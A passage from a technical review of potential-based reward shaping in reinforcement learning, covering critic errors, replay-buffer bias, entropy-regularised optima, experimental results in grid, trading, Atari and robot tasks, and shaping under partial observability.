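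The identity depends on the same conditions as exact cancellation: the potential must be zero at terminal states and kept wherever the learner bootstraps, the discount factors must match, and the rewards must be unprocessed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that it holds only approximately in their program, which normalises rewards. The critic and the policy update must also use the same shaped rewards.

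*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* adds the shaping reward before the training library records the reward, so the critic and the policy's updates both use shaped rewards. A program that trained the critic on shaped rewards but computed the policy's updates from task rewards would penalise progress. In the running example, the correct shaped values are 6.1 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. Without the shaping reward, the error for the correct step from B to C is 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, and the error for the step back to A is 0.9 × 6.1 − 5 = 0.49, so the policy would learn to go back.

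If all the conditions hold and the critic is exact, then f + Φ = V, and the temporal-difference errors are the same as without shaping. Shaping can therefore change learning only through the critic's errors and starting point.

### Which critic errors affect the policy

Let e(s) = f(s) + Φ(s) − V(s) be the critic's error in state s. The expected temporal-difference error after action a is

A(s, a) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s),

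where A(s, a) is the action's true advantage. The last term is the same for every action, so it cannot change their order. A critic that is too high by 5 everywhere does no harm either, because it shifts the estimates for all actions equally. Harm arises when different actions lead to states with different errors. In the bottom row of the corridor table, the critic is about 1.9 too high just beyond the door. With γ = 0.9, this adds about 1.7 to the estimate for crossing.

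PPO usually combines the temporal-difference errors of many steps. This method, called generalised advantage estimation, gives the error k steps later a weight of (γλ)^k, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the episode ends with zero potential, the shaping rewards in this sum add up to

−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …].

With λ = 1, the only shaping term left is −Φ(s₀), which is a baseline. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses SAC, which learns Q-values, instead of PPO, on the grounds that PPO's multi-step returns cancel the intermediate shaping terms, so shaping does not affect learning.

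That claim is too strong when λ is below 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, which give the next state's potential a weight of about 0.05, but the weights of all future potentials add up to about 0.83 in a long episode. The potential therefore guides PPO while the critic is still untrained, but through progress over roughly the next 20 steps rather than a single step. As the critic learns V − Φ, its estimates cancel this guidance.

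#### An exact condition for linear features

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao et al., 2026) proves conditions under which shaping reduces the error of an advantage estimate that uses a limited number of linear features. The method learns features of the environment without rewards. Given a new task reward, it uses these features to estimate how much better each action is than the average of a fixed policy. It calculates the immediate reward's contribution exactly and uses the features only for delayed consequences.

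Shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged but moves part of the delayed consequences into the immediate reward. The remaining error depends on how the expected value of V − Φ in the next state after each action differs from its average over the policy's actions. The mean squared error of the advantage estimate is γ² times the mean square of the part of this difference that the features cannot represent. A potential can therefore be far from V and cause no error in the estimate, as long as the difference is zero for every action or the features can represent it.

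The exact condition compares two lists of numbers. One, b, contains the contribution of each missing feature to the unshaped estimate's error, and the other, z, contains what the potential adds to each. Shaping does not increase the error if and only if

2(b · z) + |z|² ≤ 0,

where b · z is the sum of the products of matching entries and |z|² is the sum of the squares of z. With one missing feature and b = 3, a potential with z = −2 reduces the error from 3 to 1, while one with z = −7 overshoots and leaves an error of −4. Any z between −6 and 0 is safe.

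Tang and colleagues tested shaping on a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger. Only 4 of 2,400 reachable state-action pairs carried a delivery reward. Less than 1% of the delayed signal, measured by its squared size, lay in the 64 most important features. Even with exact features, an agent without shaping hardly improved on the original policy with 280 features and needed all 399 to act optimally.

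They then built potentials that supplied the part of the value function that a chosen number of leading features could not represent. With exact features, the agent could find the optimal policy using only that number of features. With learned features, the agent achieved 47%, 41% and 40% of the possible improvement when the potential left the estimator the part that 4, 16 and 64 features could represent, respectively. Without shaping, it achieved almost none.

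These potentials came from exact features and known transition probabilities. When Tang and colleagues built them from learned features, the improvement fell to 25%, 17% and 11%. They matched these results when they also estimated the transition probabilities from a million recorded steps, but got almost no improvement with 30,000 steps. But a potential that leaves the estimator only 64 features' worth of signal must itself supply more than 99% of the delayed signal. Computing such a potential is close to evaluating the policy, which is what the critic is for.

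There is no comparable condition for neural networks in general. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) extends its guarantee to function approximation by assuming that the base algorithm converges and that the approximation error is bounded. These assumptions do not establish whether a particular potential makes the values harder for the network to fit.

### Where the critic starts

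If an untrained network outputs values near zero, the equivalent unshaped critic f + Φ starts near Φ. A potential close to the true values therefore leaves the network little to learn. Müller and Kudenko note that adjusting initial Q-values directly can be difficult in deep reinforcement learning, and shifting the potential avoids this problem.

The identity helps explain the results in Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.99, the value of never escaping is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The best-performing potentials lay between −100 and −99, so the equivalent unshaped critic started close to that value. Any experience of reaching the goal then made the actions that led there look better than untried ones.

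Canonaco and colleagues prove that a good starting point helps value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state in a table. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.1 may take about 690 sweeps. If the potential is within 1 of the optimal values and the table starts at zero, about 230 sweeps are enough. The saving is only in computation, because value iteration uses a known model of the task and needs no experience.

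Neural networks have no such guarantee, because a potential that is close to V on average may still leave a jagged difference that takes many updates to fit. A potential with a large constant offset also gives the critic more to learn. If the task values are near 1 and the potentials near 100, the network has to learn outputs near −99. It can usually do this by changing a single weight that shifts all its outputs, but its estimates are wrong by about 99 until it does.

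### States that the network confuses

DQN chooses between actions by comparing their learned Q-values, so errors that differ between actions can directly change its behaviour. Suppose its network cannot distinguish two states, L with a potential of 0 and H with a potential of 10. In both states, action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 0 before shaping. With shaping, the correct values are 1 and 0 in L, and −9 and −10 in H.

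A network trained to minimise squared errors settles on the average target for each action. If half of the stored samples of a come from H, but only a fifth of the samples of b do, these averages are

a: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −4

b: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

The agent prefers b, although a is better by 1 in both states. Without shaping, the averages would be 1 and 0, and the agent would choose correctly. In general, the learned gap between a and b is

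1 − 10 × (share of a's samples from H − share of b's samples from H),

so the order flips when the shares differ by more than 0.1. The shaping rewards are exact and still cancel over every episode. The error arises because the network subtracts an average potential from each action, and the two averages differ.

Apart from sampling noise, this cannot happen if all the data come from one policy that also cannot tell L and H apart. Such a policy chooses a equally often in both states, so the share of samples from H is the same for both actions, and the network subtracts the same average potential from a and b. An agent that chooses actions using only its network's output has a policy of this kind, even if it sometimes acts at random.

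The bias returns when a replay buffer mixes data from different policies. Suppose an early policy chose a 20% of the time and was in H on 10% of its visits to these two states. A later policy chooses a 80% of the time and is in H on 60% of its visits. If the buffer contains 100 visits from each, it looks like this:

| | Samples of a | Of these, from H | Samples of b | Of these, from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
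| Early policy | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Later policy | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Whole buffer | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Within each policy's data, the shares from H are equal, and a correctly looks better than b by 1, but in the combined data b looks better by 2. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the policy stops changing, the bias fades as new samples replace the old ones. Demonstrations from a person who can tell L and H apart can cause the same bias from the start, because the person may choose different actions in the two states.

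PPO avoids this error because its critic learns one value for each state rather than one for each action, and because it discards its data after each update, so it does not mix samples from very different policies.

Shaping can also remove this kind of bias. Suppose both actions are worth 10 more in H than in L, but this time a fifth of a's samples and half of b's come from H. Without shaping, the averages are 1 + 2 = 3 for a and 0 + 5 = 5 for b, so the agent wrongly chooses b. With the potentials of 0 and 10, the averages are 1 for a and 0 for b, so it correctly chooses a. The bias therefore depends on how much V − Φ varies among the states that the network confuses.

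Designers can reduce the risk by computing the potential only from the network's inputs, so that two states with identical inputs have the same potential. The network may still fail to distinguish states with different inputs if it is too small or undertrained. If the potential uses information that the agent cannot observe, states with identical inputs can have different potentials. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, for example, the potential depended on the agent's position on the whole map, but the critic's input covered only the nearby cells.

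### Optimal policies that stay random

Some algorithms, including SAC, reward the agent for keeping its actions partly random. This is called entropy regularisation, and it helps the agent keep exploring. The best policy then chooses actions with probabilities

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ π₀(a′|s) e^(βQ(s, a′)),

where π₀ is a reference policy, β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions, and the Q-values include the value of future randomness.

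*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves that potential-based shaping also leaves the optimal entropy-regularized policy unchanged. This policy chooses each action with probability π₀(a|s)e^(βQ(s,a)) divided by the sum of that expression over all actions. As in the ordinary case, shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s). This multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^(−βΦ(s)), which cancels. If a state has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 8, π₀ treats them equally and β is 1, the agent chooses the better one about 88% of the time. A potential of 6 lowers the Q-values to 4 and 2, and the probability stays the same.

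Rewards that differ by a potential-based term fit the agent's observed actions equally well, so someone who observes only its behaviour cannot detect the shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) encounters this problem when inferring rewards from behaviour.

The entropy-regularised optimum is more sensitive to other changes in the reward. An extra penalty on an action that is already bad leaves an ordinary optimal policy unchanged, but it lowers that action's probability under entropy regularisation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant also changes the policy. In the example, doubling the rewards roughly doubles the gap between the two actions and raises the probability of the better one from 88% to about 98%. Dividing rewards by a fixed standard deviation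 therefore changes the entropy-regularised optimum, unless the program rescales the bonus for randomness by the same factor.

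## What deep reinforcement learning agents did in experiments

Shaping affects a policy-gradient agent only through its critic's errors, so it takes experiments to find out how much it helps or harms.

The most controlled comparison is the grid study by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, who trained 160 PPO agents and changed only the reward and the size of the agent's view. They pre-registered the study, fixing the conditions, measures and main statistical tests of each experiment before running it.

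### Straight-line and shortest-path distance

The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. A wall (in the task SimpleCrossing) or a line of lava (in LavaCrossing) crosses the grid, with a single opening. The map changes every episode, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it.

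One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest open path. Both were scaled to −1 at the start. Suppose lava fills the fourth row except for an opening in the second column, and the agent has walked along the third row to the sixth column. The agent is now about 4.1 cells from the goal in a straight line, so the first potential has risen to −0.49. But it has to go back to the opening, so the shortest open path is 13 moves, one more than from the start, and the second potential has fallen to −1.08.

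The shaping had the exact potential-based form, with the learner's discount factor of 0.99 and zero potential at the goal and in lava. The program then normalised the rewards, so the shaping terms cancelled only approximately during training.

Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. The main measure was the success rate on new maps, averaged over the whole run, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher. The table gives differences in this average, which ranges from 0 to 1, with p-values corrected for the number of comparisons:

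| Comparison | Task | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path against straight line | Lava | +0.39 (p = 0.014) | +0.34 (p = 0.010) |
| Shortest path against no shaping | Lava | +0.27 (p = 0.0499) | +0.35 (p = 0.007) |
| Straight line against no shaping | Lava | −0.12 (p = 1.0) | +0.02 (p = 0.91) |
| Shortest path against no shaping | Wall | −0.01 (p = 1.0) | −0.29 (p = 0.22) |
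| Straight line against no shaping | Wall | +0.02 (p = 1.0) | −0.12 (p = 0.002) |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly helped, although one of the four results only just reached significance. The straight-line potential was equally correct in form, but it gave no detectable gain, and with the smaller view it significantly slowed learning on the wall task.

The unshaped agents' failures explain the difference. During the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their lava-task episodes with the wider view ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps, most failures were timeouts, and in 88% of these the agent had not crossed the lava line. It had learned to avoid the lava but could not find the opening, and the shortest-path potential leads agents to that opening. Late in training, 6% of all episodes with the shortest-path potential timed out before crossing, compared with 23% with the straight-line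 potential.

The shortest-path potential also made the results more consistent. With the wider view, the average success rate on the lava task had a standard deviation of 0.09 across runs, compared with 0.32 without shaping. On the wall task, unshaped agents already averaged 0.89 with the wider view, which left little room for improvement.

### Deaths early in training

Both potentials increased deaths. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

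| Reward | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Shortest path | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight line | 0.533 | 0.582 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase in deaths, because any ending gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative, as theirs are. Even the potential that helped the agents learn faster more than doubled the death rate when they had the smaller view. Fatal episodes tend to be shorter than those that time out, so deaths per training step probably differ by more than these shares do.

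They also tried to keep agents away from the lava by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to it. This had no detectable effect on learning, and the death rate was 0.563, compared with 0.533 without the change. Because of the terminal rule, the change cannot deter an agent from dying. An agent loses about 0.117 when it enters a cell beside the lava, but if it then steps into the lava, its bonus is 0.118 higher than without the change. The lower potential also penalises the opening, which has lava beside it.

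### Runs that never learned

On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents with exact shortest-path shaping circled until time ran out and never learned the task. The other seven succeeded in 94% to 100% of their final test episodes, and all ten unshaped agents learned the task. Exact shaping is supposed to prevent this looping, which also caused all 20 agents with the positive-only bonus to fail.

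Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a small bonus that the agent receives on every step. The shaping reward can be split into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The bracket is the agent's progress. With a negative potential and γ = 0.99, the second part is a per-step bonus of 1% of the potential's size, which the agent gets even if it only turns around. An agent that circles at 70% of its starting distance for the whole episode collects about 2.6 in total, with about 0.3 from progress and 324 steps × 0.007 ≈ 2.3 from the bonus. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 2.0, including the task reward. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out did earn more than successful ones, with undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77 against 2.11 to 2.14.

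However, PPO discounts later rewards, so the 20-step success is worth about 1.78 and the circling about 0.97. The bonus therefore does not make circling the better policy, although it could still mislead an agent whose critic has not yet learned to predict later rewards.

To test this explanation, they added 1 to the potential of every nonterminal state. This makes the potential positive along the way to the goal, which turns the per-step bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned. When agents always took their most probable action, they repeated states in 47% of test episodes, up from 41% before the change. In the eight runs that learned, episodes that timed out now received less shaping reward than successful ones, so the change had reversed the incentive as intended. The per-step bonus therefore cannot explain all the failures.

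After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs had a training success rate below 5%, compared with three of the ten original runs. Some shifted runs may have failed because the shift gives the step into the goal a shaping reward of about −0.92, which cancels almost all of the task reward of about 0.94. Because the shift added this possible cause of failure, the test does not rule out that the bonus contributed to the three original failures.

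Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ when its view is small, because the potential depends on parts of the map it cannot see. Normalisation may also have scaled the shaping rewards badly. Three failures in ten runs are weak evidence that shaping caused the problem at all (p = 0.22 in the table).

The study covers only two small tasks, one set of PPO settings and agents without memory. The analyses of deaths and loops were exploratory, and the researchers designed the shifted-potential test after seeing the failures. They computed the potentials from the full map, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. They did not run a version that gave the distance directly to the critic, which could have separated the effect of this information from the effect of shaping.

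### Potentials close to the optimal values

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* tested the theoretically recommended potential, the exact optimal value function V*. A PPO agent acted as a broker who takes orders from clients, one of whom has private information about the price. The broker chooses how fast to trade in the open market to manage the resulting inventory. The game has a known mathematical solution, so the researchers could calculate the best trading rate and V* in every state.

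The shaping preserved the optimal policy exactly, because episodes always had 5,000 steps and started from the same state, the final potential was zero, and both the learner and the shaping used γ = 1. The expected shaped reward for an action was minus a multiple of its squared distance from the best action, which gave the agent very clear feedback.

The researchers trained five pairs of agents for 4 million steps each. Both agents in a pair started with the same weights and saw the same market movements, but only one received the shaping reward. On 250 test episodes, the shaped agents earned 1.57 more on average (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14). Their trading-rate error was 1.76 smaller (−4.50 to 8.02). On each measure, the shaped agent did better in only three of the five pairs.

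The intervals are wide enough to allow a large benefit or a substantial loss, so the experiment does not show that shaping is useless. But PPO did not reliably reach the optimum even with a perfect potential. In the paper's main comparison, the optimal strategy earned 0.13 and unshaped PPO earned −7.06, so even a true gain of 1.57 would close less than a quarter of the gap.

The policy network was probably large enough. In a simpler version of the game, where only the informed client trades, the researchers trained the same network directly on the correct trading rates. Its error when playing the game was 2.1, compared with 5.5 for PPO. The critic was more likely the problem. For 120 pairs of nearby actions in the full game, it identified the better action 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

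PPO's way of combining rewards may have diluted the feedback. With the λ of 0.99 used here, an advantage estimate draws on roughly the next 100 steps, so it mixes the score for one action with the scores of many later actions and with random market movements. Shaping also increased the standard deviation of the rewards by about 75%.

Most designers do not know V*, so Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of it, multiplied by a factor η, as the potential. The 1999 theorem does not cover this potential because it changes with every update. They prove that a tabular version still converges to values that rank actions correctly if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 the upper limit is about 0.005, but their experiments on Atari video games used factors from 0.5 to 10.

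A small example suggests why factors above the limit can work. Take a state one step from the end with a reward of 1, and let η be 2. The target for its value V is then 1 − 2V. If each update replaces V with the target, the values run 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverge. If each update moves V only a tenth of the way to the target, V settles at 1/3, as the theory predicts. DQN also learns in small steps. The size of the steps may also explain why the method worked much better with potentials from the network being trained than with potentials from the older copy that DQN keeps for its targets. While the copy stays fixed, the network can move most of the way to each target, as in the diverging sequence.

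Adamczyk and colleagues tested shaping on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level, so the agents were still far from optimal play. The counts probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of six factors for each game from the same runs they reported. Shaping also helped on a simple pendulum task but produced no significant gain on a simulated humanoid.

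### Potentials from vision-language models

Potentials can also come from models trained on text and images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, such a model compares two images of a robot at work and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns the potential from these choices while the robot learns with SAC. The shaping has the potential-based form at any given moment, but the potential keeps changing during training. Episodes end only at a step limit, so whether the shaping rewards cancel exactly also depends on how the code handles that limit.

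The researchers judged the agents by their discounted task return, which shows how close they came to the optimum. In two tasks, pressing a button and opening a window, all five runs converged towards the optimal policy within the first 200,000 steps, although the model's answers were right just 59% and 55% of the time and tended to favour the second image. In a simulated kitchen, 60% to 75% of the answers were right, but learning was slower and less reliable because the robot had more joints to control and more to explore. The accuracy of the answers alone therefore does not determine how much an agent gains from shaping. In two further tasks where the answers were no better than chance, shaping helped only slightly.

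Many runs without shaping never reached the goal and received no reward. As in the lava task, the potential's main benefit was helping the agent find the reward at all.

The same experiments included a method called RL-VLM-F, which adds the learned score directly to the reward. It helped in some tasks but interfered with learning in the button task and two of the three kitchen tasks. Under that method, wrong answers can permanently reward the wrong behaviour, whereas a wrong potential mostly lengthens training. This is the clearest practical support for the potential-based form among these studies.

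Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately gave up policy invariance. They trained language-model agents on household tasks and simple science experiments described in text. A separate, fixed vision-language model judged which milestone the agent had reached, and each milestone had a potential between 0 and 1. The shaping reward used a discount factor γ, but the program discounted later rewards by a smaller factor, γρ, when adding them up.

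With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, an action's return includes a weighted average of the potentials over roughly the next ten steps, minus the current potential. Agents therefore get a higher return if they make progress early and keep it. With ρ = 1, the intermediate potentials would cancel.

Averaged over three runs, success rates with the new method were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO in all six combinations of model and environment. The best combination reached 74.7%, so the agents did not find optimal policies. The new method used a potential and also gave each step its own credit, while ordinary GRPO gave every action in an episode the same credit. Part of the gain may therefore come from the finer credit rather than the potential.

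### Easier tuning and faster learning

Jeon and colleagues trained humanoid robots to run, ten with each type of reward. The shaping used a discount factor of 1 and the learner used 0.99. Potential-based shaping mainly made tuning easier. It sped up learning only marginally and led to a slightly higher final return, but the variance between training runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 when the same terms were ordinary rewards and 2.03 without them. Nobody knows the optimal way for this robot to run, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the robots learned it.

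They also varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The robots trained with potentials performed well across most of this range, while ordinary shaping rewards with large weights made the robots neglect the task. Much of this difference comes from the sizes of the rewards. At ten times its normal weight, the ordinary reward for staying upright is worth up to 50 per step, while following the commanded speed and turning rate is worth at most 15. With potentials, the discount mismatch leaves at most 0.4 per step from any one term at that weight.

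Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tried to predict when shaping speeds up learning. Their measure, the effective horizon, is based on a simple search algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, completes each sequence m times with random moves, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. The effective horizon is the lowest value of k + log_A(m) at which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time, where A is the number of available actions. For example, if there are three actions and the algorithm needs k = 1 and m = 9, the effective horizon is 3. Reducing the effective horizon by 1 divides the required number of steps by A.

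PPO and DQN agents trained for up to 5 million steps on each of 77 shaped versions of 33 grid tasks. The shaping used the straight-line number of moves to the goal, the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

The shaping was not exact, because the published formula adds the undiscounted change in potential and does not set the final potential to zero. An agent that opens an unnecessary door on its way to the goal therefore keeps the bonus. If the final potential were zero and the discount factors matched, shaping would change the return of every sequence from the current state by the same −Φ(s). The search algorithm would then make the same choices, and the effective horizon would not change. The changes predicted from the effective horizon presumably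 came from the nonzero final potentials.

Shaping also usually had little effect on training time. Predicting no change was typically off by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, while predictions based on the effective horizon were typically off by factors of 2.4 and 12. But Laidlaw and colleagues included only tasks that the algorithm solved optimally both with and without shaping. This excluded every case where shaping turned failure into success or the reverse, and the lava results suggest that shaping matters most in those cases.

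### Unchanged optima and safety during training

The theorem does not limit the number of accidents an agent has before it finds the optimal policy. In a simulator, a robot's fall into lava wastes a few milliseconds, so a designer may accept twice as many early falls in return for faster learning. With a physical robot, the same trade could be unacceptable.

In the lava task, the task reward does little to discourage dying. It is zero both when the agent dies and when it runs out of time, so dying only removes the agent's chance of reaching the goal. An agent that cannot yet find the goal has almost nothing to lose, and shaping with a negative potential gives it an immediate bonus for dying.

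Adding 1 to the potential would turn this bonus into a penalty. Halfway to the goal, the shaping reward for stepping into lava would change from +0.5 to −0.5. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the shifted potential only on the task without lava, so they don't know whether it reduces deaths. The shift would also penalise reaching the goal, which may slow learning, as it seemed to do on the wall task.

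Exact potential-based shaping cannot make dying worse over a whole episode. If accidents matter in themselves, the task reward has to penalize them, or the program has to block dangerous actions. Jeon and colleagues included a penalty of 100 in the task reward for episodes that ended because the robot tipped over, collided with itself or moved too fast.

A low death rate is not enough to show that training went well. On the lava task, the agents with the positive-only bonus died in 7.7% of their early episodes, far less often than any other group, because they spent their time moving in circles.

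## Shaping for agents that see only part of the state

The agents in the grid study saw only the cells around them, while their potentials came from the full map. The 1999 theorem concerns agents that see the whole state, so it does not directly cover this case.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation at each step that depends on a hidden state. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, define the agent's history as its actions and observations so far, and its belief as the probability of each state given that history.

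For example, an agent stands in a hall between two closed doors. A prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either door, and opening either one ends the episode. In the hall the agent can also listen, and the sound comes from the prize's side 80% of the time. The agent's belief that the prize is behind the left door starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after one sound from the left, and reaches 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94 after a second. Listening, walking to a door (from the hall or from the other door) and opening it each take one step, and γ is 0.9. The best plan is to listen once and then open the door on the side the sound came from, for an expected return of 0.81 × 8 = 6.48. Going straight to a door and opening it returns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average.

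### The ranking of policies stays the same

Suppose the designer knows which door has the prize and gives the agent a potential of 5 when it stands at that door and 0 elsewhere. The shaping rewards still cancel even though the agent can't tell which potential applies, because the cancellation depends only on the states in the episode. At the prize's door, the agent receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for arriving and 10 − 5 = 5 for opening it. The discounted sum is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, which equals the task return.

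Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this argument to extend the guarantee to policies that act on observations, with or without memory. Shaping preserves the ranking of these policies as long as the program handles the end of the episode correctly and the policy doesn't affect the starting potential. A robot that begins each episode where the last one ended violates the second condition, because its behaviour affects where it starts.

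Here, "best policy" means the best policy for an agent with these observations. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that such an agent generally cannot match one that sees the full state. In the example, an agent that could see the prize would earn 9 instead of 6.48.

Shaping preserves the ranking of policies only for returns measured from the start of the episode. Suppose the potential at the prize's door is 15, and compare two agents with different policies when they reach the left door. The first has heard a sound from the left, so opening the door is worth 8, and the average potential there is 12. The second walked there without listening, so opening the door is worth 5, and the average potential is 7.5. Shaping subtracts the average potential from each value, giving −4 and −2.5, so the worse policy looks better. If both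 agents could see the state, shaping would subtract the same potential from both policies' values in each state, and their ranking would not change.

### Hidden potentials, critics and noise

A critic that receives only observations can subtract only the average potential of the states that produce the same observation, not the potential of the actual state. Shaping can still give such a learner information that its critic cannot provide.

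In the example with a potential of 5, an agent without memory might ignore the sound early in training and pick a door at random. At a door, its critic's only input is which door it is, and the prize is there half the time. Without shaping, the critic values both doors at 5. After a sound from the left, the target for walking to either door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent doesn't learn which door is better. With shaping, the critic values both doors at 2.5, but walking left earns an average shaping reward of 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 and walking right earns 0.9. Adding the discounted door value of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 gives targets of 5.85 and 3.15. The true values are 7.2 and 1.8, so the shaped targets differ by 2.7, half the true difference of 5.4.

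Shaping with a potential that depends on hidden state makes some learning targets noisier. If the agent walks to a door without listening, the unshaped target is always 4.5, while the shaped target is 6.75 or 2.25, depending on where the prize is. The reward for opening the door then varies less, between 5 and 0 instead of between 10 and 0, so the potential mostly brings forward noise that the prize would have caused anyway. A potential based on a hidden feature unrelated to the reward would only add noise.

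If the potential at the start of an episode depends on the hidden state, it adds noise to the episode's return, which matters for Monte Carlo learners. Khabibullaev and Dandekar avoided this by scaling the potential to −1 at the start of every map. A critic's averages can also differ between actions, which can reverse the actions' ranking, as in the earlier example of a DQN that confuses two states.

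### Agents that observe their rewards

So far, only the learning algorithm has used the rewards. Some agents also receive their last reward as an input to the policy. Baisero and Amato point out that such an agent can infer the hidden state from its rewards, which POMDPs do not generally allow.

Suppose the agent in the example walks to the left door and looks at its reward. A reward of 4.5 means the prize is there, so the agent opens the door. A reward of 0 means the prize is behind the other door, so the agent crosses over and opens that one. The task return is 9 in the first case and 8.1 in the second, for an average of 8.55. If the designer turns off the shaping after training, the first walk always earns 0, so the agent always crosses over and finds the prize only half the time.

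| Policy | Task return with shaping on | Task return with shaping off |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a door and open it | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Listen once, then open the indicated door | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Walk left and use the reward to locate the prize | 8.55 | 4.05 |

Training selects the third policy, which is the worst of the three once the shaping is turned off. The shaping rewards cancel in every episode, so the shaped return measures the task return correctly during training. But the ranking argument applies only if a policy behaves the same under both reward functions, and this policy's behaviour changes with the rewards.

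*From Table to Cell* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason about tables, formally describes the information in rewards. If a reward carries information about the hidden state that the observation doesn't, seeing the reward lowers the remaining uncertainty about that state. This conclusion mostly restates the assumption, but it gives a way to measure the leak. In the example, the shaping reward reduces the uncertainty about the prize from one bit to zero.

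Using this information is reasonable if the agent will still receive the same rewards after training. *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Izadi and Precup, 2005) includes rewards in the belief update and reports faster planning and better solutions on several standard problems. But Baisero and Amato note that rewards are often available only in training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) gives a small example in which the best policy changes when the agent has to replace the actual rewards with a model's estimates.

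Designers can prevent the leak by giving the shaping reward to the learning algorithm but not to the policy. They can also compute the potential only from what the agent has already observed. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain that such a reward gives the agent no new information, because the agent could have calculated it in advance.

They also gave the shaping reward only to the training algorithm, not to the agent as an input, in a test with two slot-machine arms that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The agent had ten pulls and saw each payout. When the potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first, training reached the optimal strategy sooner. When they used this number directly as a reward, the agent learned to stay with the first arm that paid out, even if it was the worse one.

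### Potentials that depend on the belief

The belief is a natural basis for such a potential, because the agent can compute it from its history. A POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary decision process in which the belief is the state, so the theorem applies again. Eck and colleagues define the shaping reward for a change in belief from b to b′ as

F = γΦ(b′) − Φ(b).

They suggest three kinds of potential. The simplest averages the potentials of the possible states, weighted by the agent's belief in each. With this potential, walking to a door without listening in the example always earns 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, which adds no noise and gives the agent no information about the prize. The second measures how certain the agent is, regardless of what it is certain about. The third ranks beliefs by the order in which the agent should reach them.

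A certainty potential could be one minus the entropy, or uncertainty, of the belief in bits. It starts at 0 and rises to about 0.28 after one sound, so listening earns 0.9 × 0.28 ≈ 0.25. If a second sound comes from the other side, the belief returns to 0.5 and the agent loses 0.28. After discounting, these rewards cancel over the episode, so the agent has no incentive to listen more than the task requires. A plain bonus for certainty could keep it listening.

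The rock-sampling experiment described earlier tested three potentials. The most successful ranked beliefs, another measured certainty about the rocks, and the third was higher near a rock of uncertain quality, because the agent can check a rock more accurately from close by. None did significantly worse than planning without shaping at any depth tested.

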